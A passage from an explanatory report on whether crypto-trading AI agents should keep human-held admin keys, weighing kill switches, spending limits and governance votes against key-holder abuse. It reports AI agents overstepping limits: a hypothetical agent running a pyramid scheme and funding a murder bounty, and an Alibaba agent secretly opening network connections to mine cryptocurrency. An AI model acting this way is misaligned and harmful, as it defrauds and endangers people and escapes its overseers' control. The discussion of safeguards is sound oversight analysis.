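According to the survey, only three of the 20 projects maintained public code repositories on GitHub. That may be an undercount, because it leaves out Virtuals, which published its repaired launch code there in January 2025. If the figure is roughly right, outsiders can't inspect the programs behind most of these agents, even if they understand the contracts.

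### Harms that a retained key could limit

Some researchers worry more about agents without an off switch than about agents with one, though a buyer may see an off switch as a broken promise of decentralization. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* criticises projects that are "decentralized in name only" but also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents or rogue smart contracts".

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) covers the second danger. It argues that giving an agent cryptocurrency creates risks that giving it a bank account would not. A bank can block or reverse a payment and has to know who its customers are. On a blockchain, normally nobody can block or reverse a payment, addresses don't reveal who is behind them, and a contract can pay a stranger automatically.

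Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Marino and Juels use this case to explain three ways in which harm could arise:

- **Autonomy:** nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped.
- **Anonymity:** investigators can't trace the contract to the agent and so can't shut the agent down.
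- **Automaticity:** the agent can recruit criminals who would never trust it personally, because a contract guarantees their payment. In the example, it bets on politicians' deaths and then offers a bounty for killing them.

Retained keys would help most with the problem of autonomy. A person who could pause or replace the pyramid scheme's contract could stop it from taking money. But in the example the agent deploys the contract, so the agent would receive any admin key. Its operator could switch off the agent and still have no power over the scheme. The operator would have to arrange that power in advance, for example by giving the agent a wallet that can only deploy contracts with a human administrator.

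An admin key is less useful against a sudden mistake. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A spending limit set beforehand could have prevented the payment.

Limits can fail too. Xia and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Quantstamp of a wallet that issued session keys, which are temporary keys with restricted permissions. The holder of a session key could get around its spending limit with a particular series of calls and drain the account. A second error gave every session key the same permissions.

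In another incident that Marino and Juels mention, researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. No contract key would have helped, but whoever ran the machine could stop the mining by disconnecting it.

Retained keys do little about anonymity, because a key doesn't identify its holder. A victim who can't find the team can't ask it to use its off switch. A court can put pressure on a known team, as Walters and his colleagues found when they settled the ai16z lawsuit. An off switch also doesn't protect victims when the operator who controls it is the criminal.

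A person with a veto could cancel the automatic bounty, and a would-be killer who read the contract would know that the payment might never arrive. Marino and Juels accept that such "escape hatches" would make the harms they describe milder. Their proposed defences include kill switches, spending limits, reversible transactions and multisigs that need a human signature.

The paper proposes applying these controls only to AI agents, because other blockchain users would resist them. That would be difficult to enforce, since the paper also argues that observers often can't tell an agent's transactions from a person's. It calls for more research and doesn't measure how often agents cause such harm.

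### When the key holder is the danger

The AIXBT theft, one of the paper's opening examples, also supports the case against retained control, because the agent was still under human control but followed the wrong person's instructions.

Every admin key carries the same risk. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on cross-chain bridges in 2023, points out that the damage from a stolen key depends on how broad the administrator's privileges were. Wasabi's users lost about $4.8 million through a stolen key, and an insider could cause the same kind of loss without stealing one.

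The sums are much larger outside agent projects. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that about $200 billion in stablecoins and other tokens backed by outside assets depends on vulnerable admin accounts. Someone who took over such an account could mint unbacked tokens. An agent that kept its savings in one of these stablecoins could lose that money even if its own wallet and program were secure.

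Replacing an admin key with a vote doesn't necessarily spread the power. Xia and colleagues cite research in which an average of 6.3 percent of eligible voters took part in DAO votes, and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2 percent of the voting power. Another study examined more than 370 proposals at the exchange Uniswap and the lending system Compound and found that as few as three to five voters could decide most outcomes. Olas needed two addresses to approve changes on seven networks.

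The two sides disagree most over unlimited powers. A key that can rewrite an agent's wallet could stop a pyramid scheme, but it could also empty the wallet.

A key that can only pause payments avoids most of that conflict, but its holder could still bet on a fall in the agent's token and then freeze the agent's wallet to profit when traders panicked, or freeze the wallet and demand a ransom to unfreeze it. A team could weaken the ransom threat by giving a different group the power to lift the freeze, as long as the two groups don't keep their keys in the same place.
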